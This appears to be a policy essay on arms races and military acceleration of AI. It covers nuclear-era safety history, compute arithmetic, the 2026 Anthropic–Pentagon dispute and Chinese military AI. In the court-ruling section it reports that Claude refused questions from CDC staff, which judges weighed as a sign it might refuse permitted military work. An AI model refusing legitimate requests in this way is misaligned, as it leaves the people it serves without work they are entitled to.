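The atomic bomb's designers handled one famous safety question more carefully than the argument about racing would predict. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might make nitrogen in the air fuse, and that the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think it could not. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a 1946 report and concluded that the heated air would always lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. They still wanted further work because the argument was complicated and they lacked good measurements.

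The people building the bomb did check for the worst outcome despite their hurry. A few theorists could do this on paper while everyone else kept building, and a mistake would have killed them too. It is unclear what they would have done if the check had required a year's delay. Because the project was secret, there was also no independent review, and bomb designers did make serious errors. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb released about two and a half times the expected energy because its designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would react.

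The first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, is a clearer case of a deadline overriding caution. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and wanted to know whether the bomb worked. Groves kept to 16 July although his chief weather forecaster expected thunderstorms. Rain delayed the explosion by only an hour and a half. Fallout then drifted over ranches and small towns. Nobody had warned the residents, because that would have given away the secret.

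Two deaths at Los Alamos also seem at first to have resulted from haste. On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a plutonium core to reflect neutrons back into it. He dropped one onto the core, which briefly went critical, meaning that its chain reaction sustained itself. The radiation killed him 25 days later. In May 1946, Louis Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell over the same core, using only a screwdriver to keep a gap open. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later.

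Habit seems to explain the accidents better than wartime urgency, which can't have been the immediate cause because Japan had announced its surrender six days before the first one. Los Alamos had got used to doing risky experiments by hand while it was rushing to finish the bomb, and it kept doing them after the rush was over. Daghlian was working at night without another scientist, against the rules, and Slotin had left out the spacers that would have held the shell up. The laboratory was preparing for bomb tests in the Pacific when Slotin died, but those preparations didn't require him to use a screwdriver. It switched to remote control only after the second death.

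### Weapons that entered service before they were safe

With the first atomic bombs, crews could keep the nuclear core apart from the explosives until shortly before use. While the two were apart, a plane crash might set off the explosives but could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s the United States moved to sealed-pit weapons, which had the core built in. These could be readied much faster, and the armed forces put many of them on high alert.

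The military was already deploying nuclear weapons while engineers were still working on their safety problems. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that collects declassified documents, published an October 1961 report from Sandia, the laboratory in charge of much of this safety work. Sandia's staff recommended that no one should ever have access to a weapon alone, and that weapons should have coded controls against unauthorised use.

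Nine months before that report, a B-52 bomber had broken up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through its normal arming sequence as it fell, except for one switch, which was in the "safe" position. Sandia later judged that only that switch had prevented a major catastrophe. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Final Switch* (2013) that the weapon designers expressed much the same fears to each other in a film they made for their own laboratory, in reply to people who call fears about the accident hysterical.

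Competition with the Soviet Union helps explain why the US military accepted some risk of accidental detonation, because a weapon that is quick to use is often easier to set off by mistake. The Navy, for example, long insisted that its nuclear weapons have a removable part, which the local commander would keep until the decision to fire. According to the National Security Archive, the Navy exempted submarine missiles because the delay would have hurt readiness too much. In reports from 1955 and 1957, which the cryptographer Martin Hellman has analysed, the Army studied what chance of a premature nuclear explosion it could accept.

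But the race doesn't explain why the problems lasted so long. In 1974 a Sandia vice president, Glenn Fowler, wrote that seven types of weapon carried by aircraft needed to be repaired or retired. To support his case, Sandia's staff showed officials parts damaged by fire or crushing. Some officials took this as an attack on how they managed the stockpile, and the Pentagon mostly delayed. Years earlier, when Sandia called a new safety device a "goofproofer", Air Force officers had replied that they had no goof-offs. Defense Secretary Richard Cheney didn't permanently ban one suspect missile from bombers on peacetime alert until 1990, and by then Congress and the *Washington Post* were asking about it.

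Those weapons were already in service in 1974, so nobody was rushing to deploy them. The rivalry had got the designs accepted early, and then pride and the cost of changing them kept them in use. If that is right, a hurried decision can create risks that last for decades after the pressure to hurry has gone. No American weapon has ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion, which counts in favour of the safety engineers, but at Goldsboro only one switch prevented one.

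### Danzig's argument about losing control

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, wrote *Technology Roulette* (2018) for the Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington. The report draws a general lesson from nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks. Danzig accepts that the United States has strong reasons to seek better weapons than its rivals, but he argues that superiority is not the same as security. Superiority deters an enemy from attacking, but deterrence can't prevent accidents because they aren't deliberate.

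When the United States builds a powerful military technology, other countries soon build it too, and some of them will spend less on safety. More systems then interact in ways that no designer has tested. Danzig therefore expects the pursuit of superiority to increase the risk of losing control, though he says nobody can reliably estimate by how much. He wants the Pentagon to design systems that recover well from failure, plan for accidents as seriously as it plans for attacks, and help even its opponents keep their systems under control.

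He also distrusts the usual remedy of keeping a person in charge of the final decision. Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018) gives the example of a coding error that makes a system confuse training ammunition with live rounds. A human would still give the order to fire, and would discover the mistake only afterwards. The article also describes the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. A minor sensor fault made the autopilot switch off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane themselves.

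Air France wasn't in an arms race, which makes Danzig's examples harder to use as evidence against racing. Complicated machines fail in peacetime too. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines how military software buying and development contribute to accidents, with the navigation software on the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* as one example. The *McCain* collided with a tanker in 2017, and ten sailors died. A navy with no rival could still buy confusing software. Rivalry increases the risk when it leads armed forces to deploy machines sooner or in larger numbers, because more people then depend on them before anyone has found the faults.

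### Racing against a rival who isn't there

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and American intelligence had few ways to check. In 1958 it estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election. By September 1961, with photographs from the first spy satellites, American intelligence had lowered its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the real number was probably four.

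Kennedy sped up production of the Polaris and Minuteman missiles in early 1961, and he didn't cancel the build-up when the estimate of a missile gap with the Soviet Union proved false. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. The estimate wasn't the only cause, since the Air Force wanted a large force anyway, but it made one much easier to justify. Having more missiles also increased the chance of accidents. In December 1964 a warhead came loose from a Minuteman in South Dakota and fell about 75 feet to the floor of its silo.

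American scientists had made a similar mistake during the war. Many joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, but in 1942 Germany had given up on building one in time for the war. American investigators found strong evidence of this in late 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed, and by then the government had other uses for the bomb. Congress also worried about Japan's Fifth Generation computing programme in the 1980s, but the programme didn't overtake American computing.

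A state can rush to develop a technology even when its rival is far behind or has stopped competing, and this endangers safety as much as a real race would. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denies that there was an AI arms race at the time, but warns that people who believe in one may cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems.

### How AI differs

AI differs from all these cases first in who pays for it. In 1940 the US government could change the direction of whole fields because hardly anyone else was funding large applied research projects. Private companies already spend more on frontier AI than the Manhattan Project cost, even after adjusting for inflation, so government money would probably make much less difference to AI than it did to radar.

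Companies' discoveries also spread quickly to rivals (CNAS commentary, 2018), and finished software is far easier to copy than a bomb. Soviet spies obtained detailed information about the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union still needed until August 1949 to build reactors, make plutonium and test a copy. A thief who stole the files of a finished AI model could run it immediately, given enough suitable chips. That weakens the case for a crash programme, since a state might pay for a lead and lose it within hours. The thief would still need a great deal of hardware and skill to train the next model, so might not stay level for long.

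The mistaken belief in a missile gap lasted about four years because the Americans lacked photographs of Soviet missile bases. A mistaken belief in an AI gap could last longer, because photographs wouldn't be enough to correct it. A satellite can photograph a data centre as easily as a missile base, but the picture won't show how good the model inside is or what the company has learned about training. Test scores help, and companies publish many of them, whereas the Soviet Union never published any for its missiles. But a company can keep its best model to itself, and a good score may not translate into military usefulness.

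Software's one real safety advantage over bombs is that a developer can correct a fault within hours in every copy that it controls, while the Pentagon needed years to deal with a dangerous missile. But an update can also introduce a new fault into all of those copies at once. Sandia's engineers could trace how a bomb armed itself, from the first pull on a cord to the detonator, and place a switch where it would break the chain. Developers can't yet trace a frontier model's behaviour in that way, so they are much less certain where a switch should go.

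## How could military priority make AI development faster, and by how much?

A government can give AI developers more of the money, chips, electricity, researchers and data they already use to build better models, but it can't ensure that an invention arrives by a set date, as DARPA learned in the 1980s. It also has legal powers that no private investor has. Some of this help would bring the next frontier model sooner, while the rest would only get existing models into military use faster.

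### What a government can supply

A military contract changes what a company builds if the company would otherwise doubt that anyone would pay for it. Early makers of integrated circuits had few customers apart from the Minuteman missile and Apollo spacecraft programmes, whose orders helped them build factories and lower their prices. Frontier AI companies already have plenty of customers, and their military contracts mostly pay for military adoption of existing models. In July 2025, for example, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic up to $200 million over two years to integrate AI across the department. A contract would speed up frontier development if it paid in advance for a model not yet trained, or guaranteed enough sales for a company to borrow against them and build another data centre.

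Compute is the input most likely to speed up frontier development. With more chips, a developer can train a larger model and run more experiments on how best to train it. Under the DX rating that the U.S.-China Commission proposed, suppliers would have to fill AI developers' orders first. But the rating wouldn't create any chips, so its effect depends on whose orders are delayed. If a bank has to wait, frontier development speeds up. If another frontier developer has to wait, the favoured company speeds up while the other slows down, and the country as a whole may gain little.

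A large data centre can also wait years for a connection to the electricity grid. Governments can shorten the wait by offering land that already has power lines, or by speeding up environmental reviews. In July 2025 Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for big data centres, and the Department of Energy picked four of its own sites for them, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The order also had commercial aims, so it is poor evidence of military priority. Faster permits help only if permits are causing the delay. If a one-year review runs while the company waits three years for gas turbines, shortening the review saves no time. Companies can use the data centres to train new models or to run old ones for customers, so faster permits may speed up both frontier development and adoption.

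Researchers are harder to add quickly. A government that gives visas to foreign researchers increases the number who work on frontier AI in its own country. A government that hires engineers away from AI companies for a military programme may slow frontier development. The wartime research office similarly drew people away from other work when it sped up radar partly by taking physicists from other fields.

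Armed forces have data that companies can't buy, such as drone video and sonar recordings. These data could help a model recognise a tank or a submarine, but they probably do little for general reasoning. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon had begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use. Such tuning is a form of adoption, because it starts from a model a company has already built.

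Legal power could have a larger effect. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them first. With new legislation, a government could go further and pool several developers' chips in one project. This would speed up frontier development without adding chips, but it would also take computing power away from paying customers and end competition between the developers. No US government has tried this with AI. When the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026, it wanted unrestricted use of an existing model.

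### What slows military work down

Companies improve their models partly by seeing where users have problems, which they mostly can't do on classified networks. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic can't see what Pentagon users type into Claude, the company's main model, and learns about problems only from the feedback the Pentagon chooses to give. Secrecy would slow development more if it also covered research on frontier models, because developers could no longer learn from each other's results.

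Security clearances take time too. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared it to support classified projects. This delayed military adoption but not frontier development, since the company could keep training models in the meantime. Clearances would be a bigger problem for a secret government project to build frontier models, because they normally require American citizenship and many of the best researchers at American AI companies come from abroad.

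Serving military customers also diverts staff from frontier development. Anthropic, for example, made a separate line of models, Claude Gov, for national-security users. The resulting delay is probably small while such contracts are a small part of a developer's business. It would be larger in a crash programme, for the reason Field gives about car plants that switched to making bombers.

Some companies and employees refuse military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to the company's part in Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, and Google let the contract run out. The Pentagon found other suppliers, and the Maven system is now in use across the US armed forces, so Google's refusal had little lasting effect on adoption. A refusal might matter more for frontier development, because far fewer companies can train the best models than can analyse drone video.

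### The Pentagon's money and the companies' money

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. At that rate, almost $2 billion a day, they would spend the full value of Anthropic's two-year Pentagon agreement in under two and a half hours.

The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in 2026, less than 2% of what the four companies planned to spend that year. Its 2027 request of $54.6 billion for the autonomous warfare group equals about 7.5% of the companies' 2026 plans. Congress doesn't have to approve that request, and most of the money is for drones and the systems around them, including parts such as motors and warheads that don't help train frontier models.

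The comparison understates the Pentagon's potential influence because the $725 billion also pays for search engines, online storage and the chips that run existing models for customers. The largest training run uses only a small part of it. If Congress gave one developer $54.6 billion to spend on training alone, its next model could well come sooner, but the Pentagon hasn't asked for anything like that.

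### How much time extra compute would buy

Suppose that the compute used to train the largest models grows fivefold a year, which is close to the rate of recent years. After *t* years, a developer that starts with compute *C* has *C* × 5^*t*. If a government doubles its compute, it has 2*C* × 5^*t*. The developer then reaches any given level earlier by the time that compute normally takes to double, which is ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 years, or about five months. The same formula gives the gain from other increases:

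| Increase in training compute | Size of the increase | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Compute rises by the ratio of $54.6 billion to $725 billion | 7.5% | about 16 days |
| A new data centre adds a quarter to a developer's compute | 25% | about 7 weeks |
| A government doubles a developer's compute | 100% | about 5 months |
| A government pools three equal developers | 200% | about 8 months |
| A government raises compute tenfold | 900% | about 17 months |

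The time gained is modest because private investment is growing so fast. If compute only doubled each year, a government could gain a year with the same one-off doubling. State support would therefore save more time if private investors lost enthusiasm for AI.

The example also assumes that the developer continues to have twice the compute it would otherwise have. A single delivery of chips wouldn't achieve this. If a government adds one unit of compute to a developer that has one unit, it doubles the developer's compute. A year later the developer's own compute has grown to five units, so the government's unit adds only 20%, which saves about six weeks. After another year it saves about nine days. To keep the five-month gain, the government would have to multiply its contribution by five every year.

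If the state could raise the rate of growth, the time saved would increase each year. With sixfold instead of fivefold growth a year, a developer would reach a level that would otherwise take three years almost four months early, and one that would take six years more than seven months early. But a defence ministry would probably struggle to sustain that growth, because chip factories and power stations take years to build.

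The calculation estimates only when a certain amount of compute will be available, and nobody can reliably convert that into when a certain ability will appear. Developers also make progress by finding better training methods, which extra chips help with but don't guarantee. The best data or the right researchers might be scarcer than chips. The calculation also leaves out how quickly a military could use the resulting model.

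### When AI helps to build AI

Extra compute could save more time than this if AI does part of the research. Developers already use models to write code and run experiments, so getting a better model early helps them build the next one even earlier. The same chips can train a model or run many copies of it as research assistants, so a developer with more compute can do more research as well as larger training runs.

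Suppose that state support brings one model forward by five months, and that each month gained on one generation of models saves a further *r* months on the next. The total gain over many generations is then 5 + 5*r* + 5*r*² + …, which approaches 5 / (1 − *r*) months if *r* is below 1. The total is a little over six months if *r* is 0.2 and ten months if *r* is 0.5. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, even if the state gives no further support.

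Cunningham and co-authors found in September 2026 that this loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, so *r* in the simple example above would still be below 1. AI assistance can still increase the effect of state support, but it shouldn't yet turn a few months into a runaway lead. Research requires experiments as well as coding, and an experiment that needs ten thousand chips for a week still needs them if an AI designed it.

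The finding may not hold for long, since it describes the models of 2026. Governments could also act as if it were false even if it is true. Officials who expected *r* to pass 1 soon would think that five months could decide who leads permanently, and they might give up almost anything to be first.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best test so far of the US government's power over a frontier developer is its dispute with Anthropic, which began over two limits on military use of Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them more freedom than its commercial customers had, and allowed them to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it banned using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks people without human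 control. These bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses", a condition it soon demanded from every AI supplier. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law didn't anticipate what AI makes possible.

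The Pentagon objected to a company having any say in military decisions. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said he wanted to use AI without asking Amodei for permission to shoot down an enemy drone swarm, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic’s AI*. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception. The Pentagon also said the two limits were unnecessary because the law already prohibited the uses Anthropic feared.

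On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Congress created the supply chain risk label for suppliers who might let an enemy sabotage or spy on military systems. The judge in California later pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

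Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the armed forces. The formal designation followed on 3 March, but the officials were still negotiating. On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close".

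CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that the memo then gave commanders and contractors 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. It also reported that American forces were using Claude against Iran, and that Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month even to start replacing the tools in use in Iran.

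### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic sued on 9 March in both California and Washington, D.C., because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while she considered the case. The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other law, so the Pentagon could go on removing Claude. The judges thought the financial risk to one company mattered less than the risk of courts managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

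On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory ordered its contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them all by 1 September, almost a month before the Pentagon-wide deadline, according to memos reported by Breaking Defense (2026). On 27 August, Lin ruled that the designation before her was unlawful and permanently blocked it. For a month, a second designation remained in force for contractors, even though a court had ruled that the government had acted illegally.

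Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the company's right to free speech. She also found no sign that Anthropic could sabotage the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic can't change a model or switch it off after delivering it. To alter Claude's behaviour, the company has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. Government lawyers had argued at a hearing on 30 July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them (Fortune, 2026). If that is true, the problem applies to every supplier's models. Lin wrote that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of this kind.

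The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed. The majority didn't doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

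The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains why the rulings differ. The law in the California case requires a bad motive, such as intent to sabotage, and the D.C. majority accepted that Anthropic had none. But the majority read the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, as covering any supplier whose product might fail to do its job, regardless of intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this law also requires malice.

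The judges also disagreed about what to infer from Claude's earlier refusal to answer questions from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency. The D.C. majority took this as some evidence that Claude might refuse an order in battle. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem when it found out. The majority's worry is reasonable in principle, since developers do train models to refuse certain requests, and a contract can't remove a refusal that has been trained into the model. But the two disputed limits were only in the contract, and the Pentagon had praised Claude's performance for almost two years while they were in force.

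### What the government's power achieved

The government wanted to keep a capable model and remove the conditions on its use, but it achieved neither with Anthropic. It got the terms it wanted from OpenAI, which announced a deal with the Pentagon after the talks with Anthropic broke down. Replacing Claude took longer than the original 180 days, which ended in early September. On 11 September, officials still expected to need until October to move all classified work off Anthropic's models, according to Vincent. About eight months after the designation, a spokesperson confirmed that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

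The Pentagon accepted months of work to replace Claude, a system it already had, because it wanted control over how it used AI. If it had cared only about quick adoption, it would have kept Claude on the existing terms, at least until a replacement was ready. This suggests that military priority doesn't always mean more speed. The Pentagon's supporters would answer that an army can't plan around a tool whose supplier might object. Joel Thayer, of a think tank close to Trump, made roughly this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), where he criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that such a supplier creates. If he is right, the Pentagon gave up some speed in 2026 for more dependable adoption later.

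The effect on frontier development is harder to see. None of the measures required Anthropic to train a better model sooner. They could have slowed its development by reducing its income, and so the compute it could afford. Anthropic told the court it feared losing billions in revenue in 2026 if the measures took full effect. According to Capital Brief, an investor in defence start-ups said ten of his firm's companies were replacing Claude in their military work. The March injunction limited the damage, and the publicity also brought in customers. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that, by the company's own count, more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the first week of March.

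Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, less than six weeks after Trump's order. Ten days later Amodei was discussing it with senior White House officials, and by then the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun using it. The government wanted Anthropic's newest model while the Pentagon was trying to remove its older ones. This demand gives a company with a very good model some bargaining power, even against a government that has blacklisted it.

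Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials supported the request, arguing that the company's position strengthens America's lead in AI. The government asked the court on 18 November to refuse. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

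For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, while other federal agencies may use it. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so neither court had to decide whether the government can force a developer to hand over a model on the government's terms. It is even less clear whether the government could order a developer to build a better model.

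## Does one state's acceleration make its rival accelerate?

If the Pentagon spends more on AI, China may respond by spending more too, which would give the Pentagon a reason to raise its spending again. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began describing loops like this in equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model has two equations, which are simple enough to work through by hand. Smith (2020) writes in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that they have shaped how most later researchers think about arms races.

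### Richardson's equations

Let *x* and *y* be the effort that two rival states put into a weapon or a technology. If the states are alike, the equations are:

d*x*/d*t* = *ay* − *mx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *ax* − *my* + *g*

The left side of each equation is how fast a state's effort is changing. On the right, *a* is how strongly the state reacts to its rival's effort, and *m* is how strongly the cost of its own effort holds it back. The last term, *g*, is what Richardson called grievance, a fixed push that would remain even if the rival did nothing.

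Effort settles where the three terms sum to zero. The two states are alike, so *x* equals *y* and *ax* − *mx* + *g* = 0, which makes each state's effort *g*/(*m* − *a*). The table below sets *g* and *m* to 1. Its last column gives a state's effort when it reacts to its rival but the rival doesn't react to it.

| Strength of reaction (*a*) | Effort of each state if both react | Effort of a state that reacts alone |
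|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 1 | no finite level | 2 |

When *a* is 0.9, both states make ten times the effort they would make if they ignored each other, and neither is ahead. Once *a* reaches 1, cost no longer limits the reaction, and effort keeps growing. Richardson thought such growth could lead to war, though Smith points out that it could also lead to bankruptcy.

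The same equations give the effect of one state speeding up. Suppose a new government raises its *g* from 1 to 2 because it wants to dominate AI. If neither state reacts to the other, it gets one unit ahead. If both react at 0.5, its effort rises by 1.33 and its rival's by 0.67, so the lead is 0.67. At 0.9, the increases are 5.26 and 4.74, and the lead is 0.53. Stronger reactions therefore increase both states' effort but shrink the first state's lead.

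The last column of the table shows that a loop requires both states to react. If the states differ, effort grows without limit only when the product of their two reactions is at least as large as the product of their two cost terms. Even if the United States reacted very strongly, it couldn't cause a runaway race with China if China hardly reacted.

States also take time to react to each other. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, added a delay and found that too long a delay can upset an otherwise stable balance. For two identical states with *m* = 1 and time measured in years, their formula gives a limit on the delay of just over a year if *a* is 0.5 and about ten months if *a* is 0.9. With a longer delay, the two states' efforts swing further and further from the balance, one too high while the other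 is too low. This result assumes that a state responds to its own costs with the same delay as to its rival's arms. If it responded to its own costs at once, a delay in seeing its rival's arms would not alone upset the balance.

### What the equations leave out

Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", but governments sometimes do stop to think, and they also make mistakes.

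In the equations, each state reacts to the other's actual effort, but real officials react to an estimate of it, as the Americans did with the missile gap. If two states each react at 0.5 but both believe the rival is doing twice as much as it is, their effective reaction is 1, and effort never settles at a finite level. This is a serious problem for AI because, as Rendall and colleagues note, assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. A state that hid its effort completely might provoke no reaction, or its rival might assume the worst.

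It is also hard to tell from the outside whether two states are reacting to each other. Smith explains that military spending can grow exponentially on both sides because of pressures inside each country, such as its arms industry, or because both are responding to a third country. Commercial demand can also raise AI investment, so rising investment in both countries is poor evidence that they are reacting to each other.

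The equations don't have a strong record with ordinary weapons either. Richardson tested them on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew about as he expected, but most surveys of later work have found only limited evidence of stable reactions. India and Pakistan fitted the equations better than most rivals did from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seemed to break down at about the time both went nuclear. The equations are not a sound basis for forecasting AI spending, but they are useful for identifying what to look for in China. They point to a reaction to American effort, which could be strong for military adoption and weak for frontier development, or the other way round.

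### China's military wants AI

Official Chinese writings describe the country's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), as modernising first through machinery, then through networks and data, and now through "intelligentization", the use of AI and other new technologies. PLA doctrine is to paralyse an enemy by striking the points its forces depend on, such as sensors and communications, and AI is supposed to help find those points quickly. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that drones, unmanned vehicles and autonomous combat aircraft got more attention than tanks at a military parade in September 2025.

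The documents in that headline are the best public evidence of what the PLA is trying to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict political unrest from news and social media, or to generate deepfakes. The PLA was especially interested in systems that help commanders make decisions, partly because it thinks its officers are weak.

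Most of the requests were for small sums with deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapon, so the PLA seems to have been experimenting. The evidence leaves out classified work, and a request doesn't prove that anyone delivered the product. The requests also can't be used to calculate China's total spending on military AI. The original documents are no longer online, so the findings are hard for others to check.

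The PLA clearly has the United States in mind in what it asks for. Probasco and colleagues found many requests for technology to detect American warships and submarines, or to counter American satellites. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes the PLA's policy of looking beyond its traditional suppliers. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* treats the contest between the two militaries as one over adoption, and the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy as an attempt to match the speed at which China moves commercial AI into its forces.

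So *a* is probably above zero on both sides for military adoption. Its size is unknown, because a state can prepare to fight a rival without speeding up in response to the rival's acceleration. The PLA wanted to find American aircraft carriers long before frontier AI existed, and it published these requests before the Pentagon's 2026 strategy. A rise in Chinese orders soon after an American increase would be better evidence, but two years of requests is too short a record to show one.

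### Is China racing to AGI?

Chinese policy on AGI looks much less urgent. China's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It focuses on spreading AI through industry, mainly to help the economy and deal with demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does mention AGI, but commits only to "explore development paths" for it. Even that commitment may be weaker than it sounds in English, since the Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The government also hasn't pooled the country's compute, which a serious national AGI project would probably require.

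The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI, but their companies have far less money than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese scientists disagree about how to build it. Two of the most prominent, Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao, argue that true AGI has to be able to act in the physical world, so a bigger language model wouldn't be enough.

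Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks and governance of frontier AI, is the best-known critic of the race story, which he disputes in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that the story of a US-China race for global dominance was originally, and to a large extent still is, "a fiction". Rendall and colleagues quote a more specific claim, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

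Some people who warned about China's progress stood to gain from increased American spending on AI. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, according to Transformer, which credits the story to the New Yorker. Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

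Others used China as an argument against regulation. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Transformer's article isn't independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh, because its author co-wrote the research paper behind it with him.

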